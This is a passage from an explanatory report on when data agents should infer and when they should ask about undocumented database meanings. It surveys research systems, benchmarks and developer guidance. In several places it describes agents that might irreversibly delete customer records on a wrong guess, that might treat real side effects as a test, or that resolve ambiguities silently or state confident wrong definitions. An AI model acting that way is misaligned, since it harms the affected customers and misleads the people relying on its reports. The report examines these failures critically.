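Whether asking helps can depend on how the agent phrases the question. The method that Dong and colleagues tested uses only yes/no and multiple-choice questions, which make the replies easy to simulate. If an agent asks the owner whether C means "closed" or "current", the owner may think of the present system and choose "current". The agent would then be nearly certain of something false. An open question, such as "What does C mean in this table, and has it ever meant anything else?", gives the owner a chance to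 mention the migration. REVOIR can handle such a reply because its model generates readings again after each message and can add one that was missing.

The agent can also reserve some probability for readings it hasn't thought of. A 2% reserve makes little difference to the slide, but it limits every listed reading to at most 0.98, just below the threshold for the deletion. The agent then couldn't delete anything, however strongly the evidence favored "closed". That seems right for a column nobody has documented. The agent could justify a smaller reserve by asking someone who knows the table's history or by reading the code that wrote the values.

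### Other people's losses and repeated guesses

L has to include everyone's losses, not just the user's. If the retailer deletes current customers, those customers lose their order histories and perhaps their credit, while the manager who asked for the deletion may suffer only embarrassment. An agent that counted only the embarrassment might set L at 5, the same as for the slide, and would then delete the records without asking.

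Both research systems measure success from the user's point of view. REVOIR's agent shares the user's reward, and the user can configure the penalties. This makes sense for choosing a flight or cooking breakfast, where the user bears most of the consequences. In a company, the person giving the instruction often doesn't bear them, so someone else, perhaps the owner of the `account` table, should set the penalty for a destructive action.

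An agent can be confident enough in each assumption without being confident enough in the whole action. If the deletion depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability that all three are correct is only about 0.97, below the required 0.980. The agent should therefore apply the threshold to the whole action, including assumptions it made earlier in the run.

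The opposite problem is that the rule can undervalue a question whose answer the agent will reuse. For one slide, the owner's answer is worth 3 and costs 4, so the agent infers. If the same reading will go into ten reports, the answer is worth 30 and still costs 4. Even two reports would be enough to justify asking. An agent that considers each report separately will make the same guess ten times, with a 20% chance that all ten reports are wrong.

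Repeated questions can also become a burden. An owner who welcomes one question may ignore the tenth in a morning. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Storing the answer for other agents saves them from asking the same question.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Model developers also publish guidance on when to ask, though without formulas. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version calls for models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). This resembles the value-of-information test, since an action is sensitive to an assumption if a different assumption would call for a different action. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published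 in March 2026, adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

OpenAI replaced the Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds them similar in practice. By that account, the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. For the retailer's slide, covering several readings could mean giving both counts.

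The guidance on irreversible steps is mostly about side effects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version expands the guidance on controlling and communicating them. The model must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This matters for data agents because one that wrongly decides it is working on a practice copy might see no loss in deleting accounts.

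Mowshowitz also points out that controlling side effects used to be a root-level principle, which users can't override, and is now a user-level one, which they can. He regrets the change but reports the view of Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference because of what users could already do. In the retailer's case, the change would be a problem if the manager could waive the precaution on behalf of customers who have no say. Other parts of the Spec may prevent that. According to Newsroom America's summary, the model should take into account the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people affected.

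Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action, as Mowshowitz notes. But the text released in January 2026 gives specific guidance on when to stop and ask, and it is very close to the value-of-information rule. It says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It also advises special caution about destructive actions, because the moment just before one is usually when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

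Both companies' guidance would probably lead to the same choices as the arithmetic, which are to infer for the slide and ask before the deletion. Written guidance has the advantage that an agent doesn't need to know whether p is 0.97 or 0.99 to recognize that a deletion is hard to undo. But a phrase like "as appropriate" leaves the difficult judgment to the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

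Guidance about a user's intent also covers only part of the retailer's problem, because the agent knows what the manager wants but not what C means.

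## Inferring meaning from evidence and from written definitions

An agent that can work out a column's meaning for itself doesn't have to interrupt anybody. It can examine the names, the values, the links between tables, past queries, the code that loaded the data and any documents that exist. These differ in strength, and also in what they are evidence of. For finding out what a code such as C means, a reasonable ranking, from strongest to weakest, is this:

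| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Loading code | Which program wrote a value, and under what condition | That the code on file is the code that ran |
| Documents | What somebody intended a field or term to mean | That the definition still holds for every row |
| Past queries | How people have used a column and joined tables | That they used them correctly |
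| Links between tables | Which rows refer to the same thing | What role the link plays, such as buyer or recipient |
| Value patterns and checksums | The format of the values, and whether it changed | What the values mean to the business |
| Names | What the designer probably had in mind | That the values match the name |

Which source is best depends on what the agent needs to know. The values in the data are the best evidence of an identifier's format, but the agent can learn what the company counts as revenue only from a document or a person.

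Mike Helwig, an independent researcher, built a similar ranking into Rosetta, a system that writes documentation for undocumented columns. Helwig's August 2026 paper, *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*, describes eight levels of evidence. Each level sets a maximum for Rosetta's confidence in a definition, whatever confidence score the language model gives. The maximum is 0.50 if the model has only examined the values, 0.85 if the values pass a checksum, and 0.90 if a document directly states the meaning. It rises to 0.95 if people have accepted at least three queries that use the column, and to 1.00 if a reviewer has approved the definition.

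Ranking past queries above documents is questionable because three analysts may share the same wrong assumption, and correct queries in 2018 would have treated the retailer's C as "closed". The maximums also had little effect. When Helwig removed them all, the outcome changed for only one of 41 questions.

### Names, values and links

Column names are weak evidence of meaning because nothing forces the values to match them, but language models rely on them heavily. In one of Helwig's tests, a model given column names and sample values recovered about 75% of the words in the full names people had written for the columns. When Helwig replaced the column names with meaningless ones, the model recovered 7%. For the meanings of codes, which depend more on the values, the figure fell only from 30% to 24%.

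Helwig also built seven columns whose names were misleading or uninformative. Four had names like `credit_card_number` but held ordinary numbers or text. The other three had names like `c7` but held valid card numbers, email addresses or bank account numbers. Rosetta classified all seven correctly from their values, whereas a program that relied on the names would have misclassified them all.

A checksum is the strongest evidence that values alone can give. An International Bank Account Number (IBAN), for example, contains two check digits. To test one, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. About one in 97 random strings passes, so a column in which a thousand different values all pass almost certainly holds bank account numbers. The test can't show whether the accounts belong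 to customers, suppliers or staff, so Rosetta gives a checksum a lower maximum than a document that states what the column is for.

Few columns have checksums. Helwig scanned 39,157 columns in 2,996 public tables and found three that passed a checksum test, far below the predicted few percent. Government agencies may remove such columns before publishing a table, so company databases could have more.

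Links between tables help an agent work out what a table is about. A foreign key is a column whose values refer to rows in another table, as `customer_id` in a table of orders refers to customers. When nobody has declared these links, an agent can look for columns whose values all appear in another table's identifier column. These overlaps are often accidental, because the rows in many tables are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Matching names produces fewer false links but also finds fewer real ones. Using names and types alone, Rosetta found 49 of 103 links in ten BIRD databases and proposed no false ones, but it found none after Helwig removed the names.

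DBAutoDoc, a documentation tool by Nagarajan and Altman, combines statistics with a language model. They tested it on AdventureWorks, a Microsoft sample database, after removing its 91 declared links. Statistical tests on the values produced 76 candidate links, of which 15 were correct. The model produced 84, of which 75 were correct. The program then applied fixed filters, such as rejecting a link if fewer than 75% of the values appear in the target column, and had the model review the remaining candidates. The final list had 100 links, 90 of them correct.

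Nagarajan and Altman score this by F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found. The full system scored 94.2%. They say the model alone scored 71.7% and the system's filters and other fixed steps added the other 23 points. But by their own counts, 71.7% is the score for the combined proposals of the model and the statistical tests. The model's 84 proposals alone would score about 86%, which would make the gain eight or nine points. AdventureWorks may also have been in the model's training data.

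Once DBAutoDoc has the links, it describes the tables in order and revises each description in light of the tables connected to it. An `Orders` table may look like a plain list of purchases until the table of order items shows that one order can ship in several parts. The process costs less than a dollar per 100 tables. Nagarajan and Altman give the system an overall score of 96.1%, but 35% of that score depends on whether a description exists and the model is at least moderately confident in it, not on whether it is right. A confident but wrong statement that C means "closed" would earn full credit on that part of the score. They plan to have experts rate the descriptions but haven't yet done so.

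### Past queries

Past queries record how people who knew the data used it. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026) used about 500,000 queries from an Amazon analytics database to describe 240 undocumented tables. Their program counts how often queries join each pair of tables. A language model reads sample queries for each table, writes a description and lists the business concepts the table covers, such as "time off" or "approval rate". When a user asks a question, the program finds tables that cover the concepts in the question, then follows the usual joins to other tables it may need.

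The rival system picked the 12 tables whose descriptions were most similar to the question. On 35 questions about the Amazon data, 25 of them written by a language model, two data engineers preferred the new system's queries in 70% of cases and the rival's in 10%. On BEAVER, a public benchmark of company databases, 95.7% of the new system's queries ran without an error, compared with 60.8% of the rival's. A query can run without an error and still do the wrong thing, as the retailer's mistaken deletion would. A language model also compared the quality of the two systems' BEAVER queries, and rated the new system's better in 45.5% of cases and the rival's better in 34.0%.

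Neither test shows how much the query logs contribute. BEAVER has no logs, so Akgül and colleagues generated its table descriptions from schema files. In both tests, the competing method received the same descriptions, so the tests compared two ways of searching them.

Logs can also reflect outdated usage. The program gives more weight to joins that appear more often, regardless of when people ran the queries. If the retailer's analysts wrote thousands of queries before 2019 that treated C as "closed", an agent that counts queries in the same way might adopt that meaning. It should check the date of each query and whether the company still relies on the result.

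### Testing a guess against the data

An agent can also guess what data means and run a query that would show if the guess is wrong. *APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL system built around this idea. Before seeing the schema, the model plans how to answer the question, so that familiar-looking column names don't influence the plan. It then narrows the schema to a set of candidate columns, guesses the role of each one, and runs small queries on every remaining table to check those guesses. It can run more checks while writing the final query, using a fixed list of common traps. If the plan involves ranking rows, for instance, the list includes an instruction to look for empty values in the column that determines the order.

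To measure what exploration adds, Cao and colleagues gave eight models 120 questions from the Snowflake-hosted version of Spider 2.0, along with the columns that each answer needed. These are the execution accuracies for four of the models:

| Model | Without exploration | With exploration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.5% | 66.7% |
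| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.8% | 67.5% |

The models already had the right columns, so the gains must come from learning about the formats and values inside them. Exploration also helped the system choose columns. In a separate test on the same 120 questions, APEX-SQL kept all of the reference query's columns 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% without the queries on real data.

On the full benchmarks, APEX-SQL scored 70.7% on BIRD's development questions and 53.0% on the Snowflake-hosted questions, only 0.2 points higher than a rival system that used the same model. All these models are now old, and newer ones do much of this exploration without special software.

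A check is useful only if it could count against the guess. Suppose the retailer's agent guesses that C means "closed" and looks at a few C accounts from 2014. It will probably find them idle and become more confident. It would learn more from C accounts created after 2019, because "closed" and "current" predict different things about them.

### Recovering meaning without names

Helwig's main experiment tested how much of a column's meaning a system can recover from the data when the names are useless. Helwig replaced the table and column names in 11 BIRD databases with meaningless ones and withheld the documentation that the benchmark's creators had written. The study then compared three methods on 680 columns:

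- a pattern classifier with no language model, which recognizes formats such as dates, email addresses and lists of codes
- a language model that saw each column's type, its most frequent values and its neighboring columns
- Rosetta, which gave the same model the classifier's findings as well and asked it to decline when a column's purpose was unclear

The score is the share of the meaningful words in the human documentation that a method reproduced, averaged over the columns it chose to describe:

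| Method | Columns described | Full name | Description | Meanings of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern classifier | 100% | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
| Language model alone | 94% | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.205 |
| Rosetta | 42% | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.292 |

Helwig's headline result, which covers only full names, is that Rosetta was 0.475 accurate on 42% of columns, compared with 0.223 on 94% for the same model used directly. A score of 0.475 means that Rosetta reproduced just under half of the words on average, not that it got just under half of the names right. Its lead over the model alone was statistically significant only for the meanings of codes.

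The two averages also cover different columns. On the 283 columns that both methods described, Rosetta scored slightly lower than the model alone, by 0.033 for names, 0.088 for descriptions and 0.043 for codes. Rosetta's average is higher because it leaves out many columns that the model alone describes badly, not because it writes better descriptions.

Rosetta chose sensibly which columns to describe. The model alone adequately described 48% of the columns that Rosetta described, but only 11% of those that Rosetta declined. The classifier's findings seem to have guided the choice, since Rosetta described 55% of the columns where the classifier had found a pattern and 29% of the others. Although Rosetta's prose is no better, its choice of which columns to decline is useful to a data agent, because an agent that knows which definitions are missing can look for them elsewhere.

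Those results come from Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Helwig repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Rosetta described 82% of the columns, and its lead over the model alone disappeared. Rosetta was also no longer more likely to describe a column where the classifier had found a pattern. It described a football player's height as a body weight in kilograms, and a superhero's ID number as an hour of the day. Sonnet had essentially the same evidence as Gemini, but Rosetta relied only on an instruction in the prompt to make the model decline, and Sonnet seldom followed it.

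Helwig then took part of the decision away from the model. Under a new rule in Rosetta's code, the program refuses to store a description if the classifier found no pattern in the column. Helwig wrote down six predictions before building the rule and also tested it on a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The scores here combine the three measures:

| Model | Columns described, without rule | With rule | Score, without rule | With rule |
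|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 28% | 0.338 | 0.333 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 34% | 0.173 | 0.248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 39% | 0.210 | 0.257 |

The rule forbids some descriptions, so their number had to fall. The higher scores for the two Claude models show that the rule mostly removed their poor guesses. Gemini had already declined to guess in most cases where it would have guessed poorly, so the 99 descriptions the rule removed were about as good as the ones it kept.

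A similar rule worked much better for medical codes. Helwig asked the models to interpret values from a clinical database. These included diagnosis codes from ICD-9, a published classification, and US drug codes, which can't be interpreted without the registry that lists them. Gemini decoded 95.5% of the diagnosis codes and attempted none of the 44 drug codes. Sonnet did almost as well on the diagnosis codes but attempted 43 of the drug codes and got about nine in ten wrong. A rule that allows only published code systems blocked every drug code and no diagnosis codes.

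The meaning of the retailer's C, like that of a drug code, depends on a list that isn't in the database. But Rosetta's rule for column descriptions would probably still allow a guess about `status_cd`, because a few letters repeated over thousands of rows match the classifier's pattern for a list of codes. The match correctly identifies the column as a list of codes, but it isn't evidence of what the letters stand for.

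Helwig, the study's only author, also designed the system it tests. Helwig is unusually open about what went wrong, including failed predictions and a bug that had distorted earlier results, but someone else still needs to test the findings. BIRD's databases are also public, so a model might recognize a table of racing drivers from its values. Rosetta also uses its definitions to decide which questions to answer, as a later section explains.

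### Written definitions

An agent can't infer a convention from data that contains no evidence of it, so somebody has to write it down. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, measured how much written definitions help. Both work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software and so benefits if companies believe such definitions matter.

Their April 2026 experiment used a Microsoft sample database about a fictional retailer, Contoso, with 25 tables and sales from 2007 to 2009. Three models answered 100 questions twice, once with the schema alone and once with the schema and a document of about three pages. An analyst had written the document, which explains which tables to use, how to calculate common measures, and how the data departs from what one would expect. Each model had one attempt at each question and couldn't explore the data. The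 reference query for one question needed too much memory to run, which left 99:

| Model | Schema only | With the document | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 23.2 |

The document made far more difference than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.7 got 22 questions right only with the document, but it got five others right only without it.

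Many of the errors the document prevented involved conventions. One table records the stock in each store every day, and models without the document often added up all the days, which gave totals about a thousand times too large. When a question mentioned "last quarter", they counted back from today's date and found nothing, because the data ends in 2009. They also didn't know that "sales" meant online sales unless the user said otherwise. Even with the document, about 30% of the answers were wrong, many of them to questions requiring percentiles, correlations or complicated queries that the document didn't cover.

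An agent that could explore the data would probably notice an empty result for "last quarter" and might notice the impossible stock totals, but it could not learn from the data what people at Contoso mean by "sales". The experiment therefore probably overstates how much the document would help such an agent, although some of the gain should remain.

The questions also favored the document, because Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included some that depend on the dataset's conventions. They say only that the analyst hadn't seen the questions "in their final form", so the analyst may have seen earlier drafts. A company whose analyst wrote definitions without knowing the questions might gain less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own, but it graded both conditions, so any bias should have little effect on the gains.

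The experiment put definitions in a document in the model's prompt, which a model can ignore. In a product like Cube's, the model requests a measure by name, and the software builds the SQL from the stored definition or returns an error if there isn't one. The experiment is evidence for writing definitions down, but it didn't test whether software like Cube's does better than a text file.

The experiment by Patel and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's short notes to itself added 19 points and its longer schema notes slightly lowered accuracy, seems at first to contradict the idea that facts about the data are what an agent needs. The short notes contain almost no facts about particular databases. They run to about 400 words and mostly tell the agent when a check is worth making:

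- Before joining two tables, try the keys on a few records and measure how many rows match.
- Don't search for a keyword as a substitute for a category that the database doesn't record.
- Treat a missing row as a "no" only if the table covers everyone it should.

The last of these would have helped with the Social Security file, in which a missing date of death didn't mean the person was alive.

The model had feedback on which of its sample answers were wrong, and it wrote these notes in under three minutes for $1.09. The schema notes saved the agent some exploration, but they took 57 minutes, cost $9.60 and filled 162 kilobytes, about 64 times as much space.

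The most likely explanation is that the schema notes mostly repeated what the agent could find for itself, whereas Cube's document contained decisions that nobody could infer from a schema. If so, a company with limited time should write down its conventions and exceptions first and leave the list of tables to the agent. The evidence is thin, because Patel and colleagues tested only one set of each kind of notes, and a slight drop over 42 questions could easily be chance.

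### When a definition and the data disagree

Whether a written definition should override contrary evidence depends on the kind of definition. Some definitions set a rule. If the finance department defines revenue as excluding staff-discount sales, a table full of those sales is not evidence against the definition. The agent should follow the definition if the department has the authority to set it and it applies to the period the data covers.

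Other definitions describe what is already in a column, and these can be false. If the retailer's data dictionary defines C as "closed", that is a claim about how people and programs have filled in `status_cd`. Suppose the agent starts out 95% sure that the claim is true of newer accounts, which is odds of 19 to 1. In the tally of C accounts, about 4% of those from 2017 had a recent order, compared with 72% of those from 2020. Suppose also that those rates are typical of closed and current accounts. A randomly chosen newer C account is then 18 times as likely to have a recent order if C means "current" as it is if C means "closed". Finding one such account with a recent order makes the odds about even, and finding a second makes them about 17 to 1 against the dictionary's definition.

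A little contrary evidence can outweigh a generally reliable document if that evidence would be very surprising were the document right. A vague mismatch, such as a few more Cs than usual, shouldn't have the same effect. Because the evidence here concerns only the newer accounts, the agent should narrow the definition to rows that the old system last wrote instead of discarding it.

A conflict between the data and a written definition shows that something is wrong, but not what. If many accounts with an N in `active_flag` placed orders last week, the dictionary's definition of the flag may still be correct, because the nightly job that updates the flag may have stopped. In that case, an agent that rewrote the definition to fit the data would be documenting the effects of the failure as the flag's meaning. The job's records would settle the matter better than more analysis of the flag.

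DBAutoDoc and Rosetta treat human approval differently. In DBAutoDoc, the model can never overwrite a description that a person has verified, and it relies on that description when it describes neighboring tables. This stops the model from replacing knowledge with guesses, but an entry verified in 2018 would also remain after the change of system and could cause errors in the neighboring descriptions. In Rosetta, a person's approval covers only the exact definition they approved, and it lapses when a newer fact replaces that definition. A checksum can also count against a proposed definition if the values pass it but the definition describes another kind of value. Rosetta's approach is safer for a company whose codes change, as long as the old definition stays on file with its dates for anyone reading old rows.

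The retailer's agent can use its corrected reading of C for the slide and note that it differs from the dictionary. Before deleting anything, the agent should tell whoever maintains the `account` table about the conflict, because the corrected reading could still be wrong about an old account that a customer reopened.

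## Asking: detecting the gap and following through

The retailer's agent has to notice that something about C is unclear, work out what the problem is, ask someone who can answer, and wait until the matter is settled. An agent that fails at any of these four steps may do no better than one that never asks.

### Noticing that something is unclear

Models often resolve an ambiguity without mentioning it, even when they could have worked out every reading. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a request for the "average rental price per day" of some films, which can be read in two ways. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50.

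They wrote 204 sets of three requests that were identical except for one such choice. One request asked for the first reading, one for the second, and one left the choice open. They told four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, to state any assumptions and provide queries for other readings. Even so, when a model could compute each reading on request, it returned both for the open request only 15% to 58% of the time. A model that writes better SQL won't necessarily do better here, because these models usually could compute both readings and didn't.

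Liu and Erdelt (2026), in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, compared two ways of getting a model to find ambiguities and ask about them. In the first, the model reads the request, the schema and any documentation, lists every ambiguity it can find, and writes a question about each. In the second, it writes ten different queries for the same request, then writes questions about where they differ.

The two methods tend to find different gaps. For example, one request was for a function that calculates a vehicle's "completion status" from its distance data. When the model read the request, it asked what format the result should have. When it compared its own queries, it asked what should happen if the total distance was zero, which would mean dividing by zero.

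The test used 300 tasks from BIRD-Interact, the benchmark from which Li and colleagues drew BIRD-Lite, with 1,550 marked ambiguities. These are the shares that one of the models, GLM-4.5-Air, found:

| What is unclear | Flagging terms | Comparing queries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operation or ranking the user wants | 94% | 82% | 96% |
| Which table or column a term refers to | 87% | 70% | 96% |
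| Sort order | 68% | 49% | 75% |
| How to join tables when rows are missing | 30% | 51% | 62% |
| How to treat empty values | 21% | 35% | 41% |
| How to round | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| All ambiguities | 62% | 60% | 70% |

Flagging terms works well for vague wording but misses many choices that a model makes only while writing SQL. Comparing sampled queries finds more of those choices but misses a vague word if the model interprets it the same way each time. Neither method helps much with rounding. The sampled queries differed in rounding in 44% of the tasks where it mattered, but the model seldom asked about the difference, perhaps because it treated rounding as cosmetic.

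Across four models, the combined method found 61% to 72% of the ambiguities. The scoring explains some of the misses, because the benchmark sometimes counts one missing definition as two ambiguities and credits a question about it with finding only one.

Finding more ambiguities didn't always improve results. Liu and Erdelt gave the questions to an agent that could ask only a few of them. The questions from flagging terms raised its score by 2 to 7 points, depending on the model, but adding those from comparing queries made almost no further difference. Most of the added questions concerned details that the benchmark treats as non-critical, and they gave the agent a longer list to choose from.

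*Probing Ambiguity* describes a third approach, in which an agent receives one interpretation, searches for a valid alternative, and gives that alternative a confidence score.

All three methods could miss the retailer's problem. "Closed" is an ordinary word and `status_cd` looks like the right column, so the model might flag nothing. If it wrote ten queries, some would probably use `active_flag`, which would at least reveal a choice between columns. But the queries that used `status_cd` would probably all treat C as "closed", and their agreement would hide the change in 2019. These methods reveal different readings of a request only if the model produces them, and it may never produce a second meaning for C. The tally of codes by year would reveal the change, so an agent working with undocumented data should look for gaps in the data as well as in the request.

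### Finding the source of the problem

An agent that knows a request is unclear, but not why, is likely to ask about the wrong thing. *CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with a known source of ambiguity. A program took clear questions from Spider and BIRD and replaced a column's name with a term that fits several columns, such as "date", which could mean the date a customer made an insurance claim or the date the insurer settled it. The program recorded each inserted term and the columns it could mean.

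They used the questions to test AMBISQL, the tool by Ding and colleagues that looks for ambiguities and asks users about them:

| Questions | Ambiguity detected | Source correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, one ambiguous column | 99.6% | 57.8% |
| Spider, two ambiguous columns | 100% | 20.4% |
| BIRD, one ambiguous column | 98.9% | 50.1% |
| BIRD, two ambiguous columns | 100% | 5.4% |

The detection rates are of little use, because every question was ambiguous and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The figures for identifying the source of the ambiguity are more informative. They may understate performance somewhat, since some of the errors involved confusing two types of ambiguity. The BIRD set also has only 45 questions with two ambiguous columns. Still, a tool that finds the source about half the time will often ask the user a question that doesn't help.

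The ABISS results seem to show the opposite. The models Sullutrone and colleagues tested missed about half of the ambiguous questions, but when they detected that a question was ambiguous or unanswerable, they named the right subcategory about 90% of the time. Detection differs because AMBISQL is designed specifically to find ambiguities, whereas the models in ABISS could classify a question as having no problem.

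The two tests also define the source of a problem differently. In ABISS, a model has to name the kind of problem, while in CLARITY it has to identify the term and the columns involved. An agent could correctly classify the meaning of C as missing knowledge without realizing that the answer depends on which system last wrote the row.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Sullutrone and colleagues concluded that the main weaknesses were naming the subcategory and using the user's reply. The December version instead emphasizes failures to notice the ambiguity and to ask. Even the July figures fit the later view fairly well. On the BIRD questions, the best model recognized the type of 70.5% of questions and named the subcategory of 59.1%, so when it recognized the type, it also named the right subcategory 84% of the time.

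When a model in ABISS asked a relevant question and received the reply, its SQL was only 1.8 to 2.8 points less accurate than when it had the information from the start. Most of the accuracy lost when information was missing came from models answering without asking.

### Choosing whom to ask

The person who makes a request and the person who looks after the data usually know different things. In the retailer's case, at least three people might have to answer:

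| What the agent needs to know | Who probably knows |
|---|---|
| What the deletion is for, and whether hiding the accounts would be enough | The manager |
| What C means, and whether its meaning has changed | The owner of the `account` table |
| Whether the retailer must keep the records for tax purposes | The finance or legal department |

The agent may be able to find the table's owner in a provenance record or in the history of the code that loads the table. If it can't, it could ask the manager to name someone who would know, since a manager has a reasonable chance of answering that.

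Researchers have mostly tested agents with one simulated user, so their tests miss the problem. In *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instruct their agents not to ask the user about column names or stored values, on the grounds that the user doesn't know them. That makes sense when the user is a manager, but an agent that followed this instruction in the retailer's case would have nobody to ask about C.

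In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the simulated user is in effect both the manager making the request and the owner of the data, because it sees the relevant parts of the reference query. In one task, the agent has to rank a museum's artifacts by how urgently they need care. It asks whether to use a column called `ConservePriorityScore`, and the user says no and later supplies the exact formula. In a company, asking only the person who made the request would probably help less than it does in these tests. None of these experiments shows whether an agent can pick the right person to ask, because there is only one.

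### Wording the question

A poor question about C, sent to the manager, would be:

> Should I use `status_cd = 'C'` to find the closed accounts?

The manager may say yes just because the suggestion sounds reasonable. The agent would then be more confident without having learned anything. The agent also doesn't mention that it is about to delete the accounts, so the manager has no reason to check with anyone else.

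A better question would go to the owner of the table:

> I've been asked to delete the closed accounts in `account`. About 4% of the status C accounts created in 2017–18 have ordered in the past year, compared with about 73% of those created in 2020–21. What does C mean in this table, and has it ever meant anything else? I won't delete anything until you reply.

The figures might remind the owner of the migration, and the owner can see what depends on the reply.

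The best format for a question depends on what is missing. The system in *ARCS* (2026) can ask for a choice from a list, a value with a comparison such as "greater than", or an answer in the user's own words. A list suits the question about Fresno schools, where the only options are the city and the county. A value suits "underage patients", because the agent needs an age. For C, the owner should be able to answer in their own words.

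Some questions make sense only after another has been answered. If the owner says that C changed meaning in 2019, the agent also needs to ask how to recognize an old account that a customer has since reopened, which would be pointless if C had never changed. Liu and colleagues call this chain ambiguity. In their example, a request could refer to an amount of money or a length of time, and the agent needs to ask about excluding refunds only if the request refers to money.

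The study tested 12 models, most of them now old, on 514 conversations of this kind built from BIRD questions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the right query in 35.9% of the conversations. Models that asked more often were no better at finding both of the linked questions, so telling a model to ask more probably wouldn't fix this.

An agent can sometimes avoid asking the user for clarification by answering every reading of a request. Xu and colleagues tested a method that checks whether a request is ambiguous and, if so, writes a separate query for each reading. In simulated conversations, it required 35 to 41 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking for clarification. Commercial assistants don't answer every reading by default, according to Xu and colleagues. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question that it classifies as ambiguous, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification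 where the people who set it up have told it to. Microsoft's Fabric data agent also relies on such instructions. The agent could give the manager two counts for the slide, but it can't follow both readings when one means deleting an account and the other means keeping it.

### When an answer still helps

The value of an answer depends on how much work the agent has already done based on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from a task's instructions and supplying it at a set point during the run. The study used 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results show how useful it was at each point, regardless of whether an agent would have noticed it was missing.

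The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that require software tools. "Goal" information concerns what the agent should produce, and "input" information concerns which data it should use. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the agent received the information | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
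| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first action or two. An agent that has misunderstood the goal needs to find out almost immediately. Information about inputs also helps most at the start, but its remaining benefit fades more slowly, possibly because the agent can discover some of that information by exploring.

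Gulati and colleagues overstate how quickly answers lose their value. They conclude that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task and that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On MCP-Atlas, about a quarter of the benefit of goal information remained at 30%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The samples are also small, and the goal figures for MCP-Atlas come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

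In a separate test, three models could ask a simulated user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The first two would have asked far too late to correct a misunderstood goal on MCP-Atlas, though these models are about a year old.

The retailer's agent should ask the manager what the deletion is for before it starts. It can't ask the owner a good question about C until it has counted the codes and found that C is a problem. That delay does no harm while the agent is only reading data, since it can rerun a query with the right definition. But the agent needs the owner's answer before it changes any data. After a deletion, learning that C meant "current" is useful mainly for deciding what to restore.

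### Holding off until the question is settled

An agent can notice several gaps, ask about some of them, and go ahead without resolving the rest. Li and colleagues first tested whether their agent was asking too few questions on BIRD-Lite. It got 64.9% of the tasks right when told to ask two questions before submitting its query, and 88.9% when told to ask ten.

When the agent decided how many questions to ask, it averaged only 2.3 per task but got 74.3% of the tasks right. It could probably tell to some extent which tasks needed more questions.

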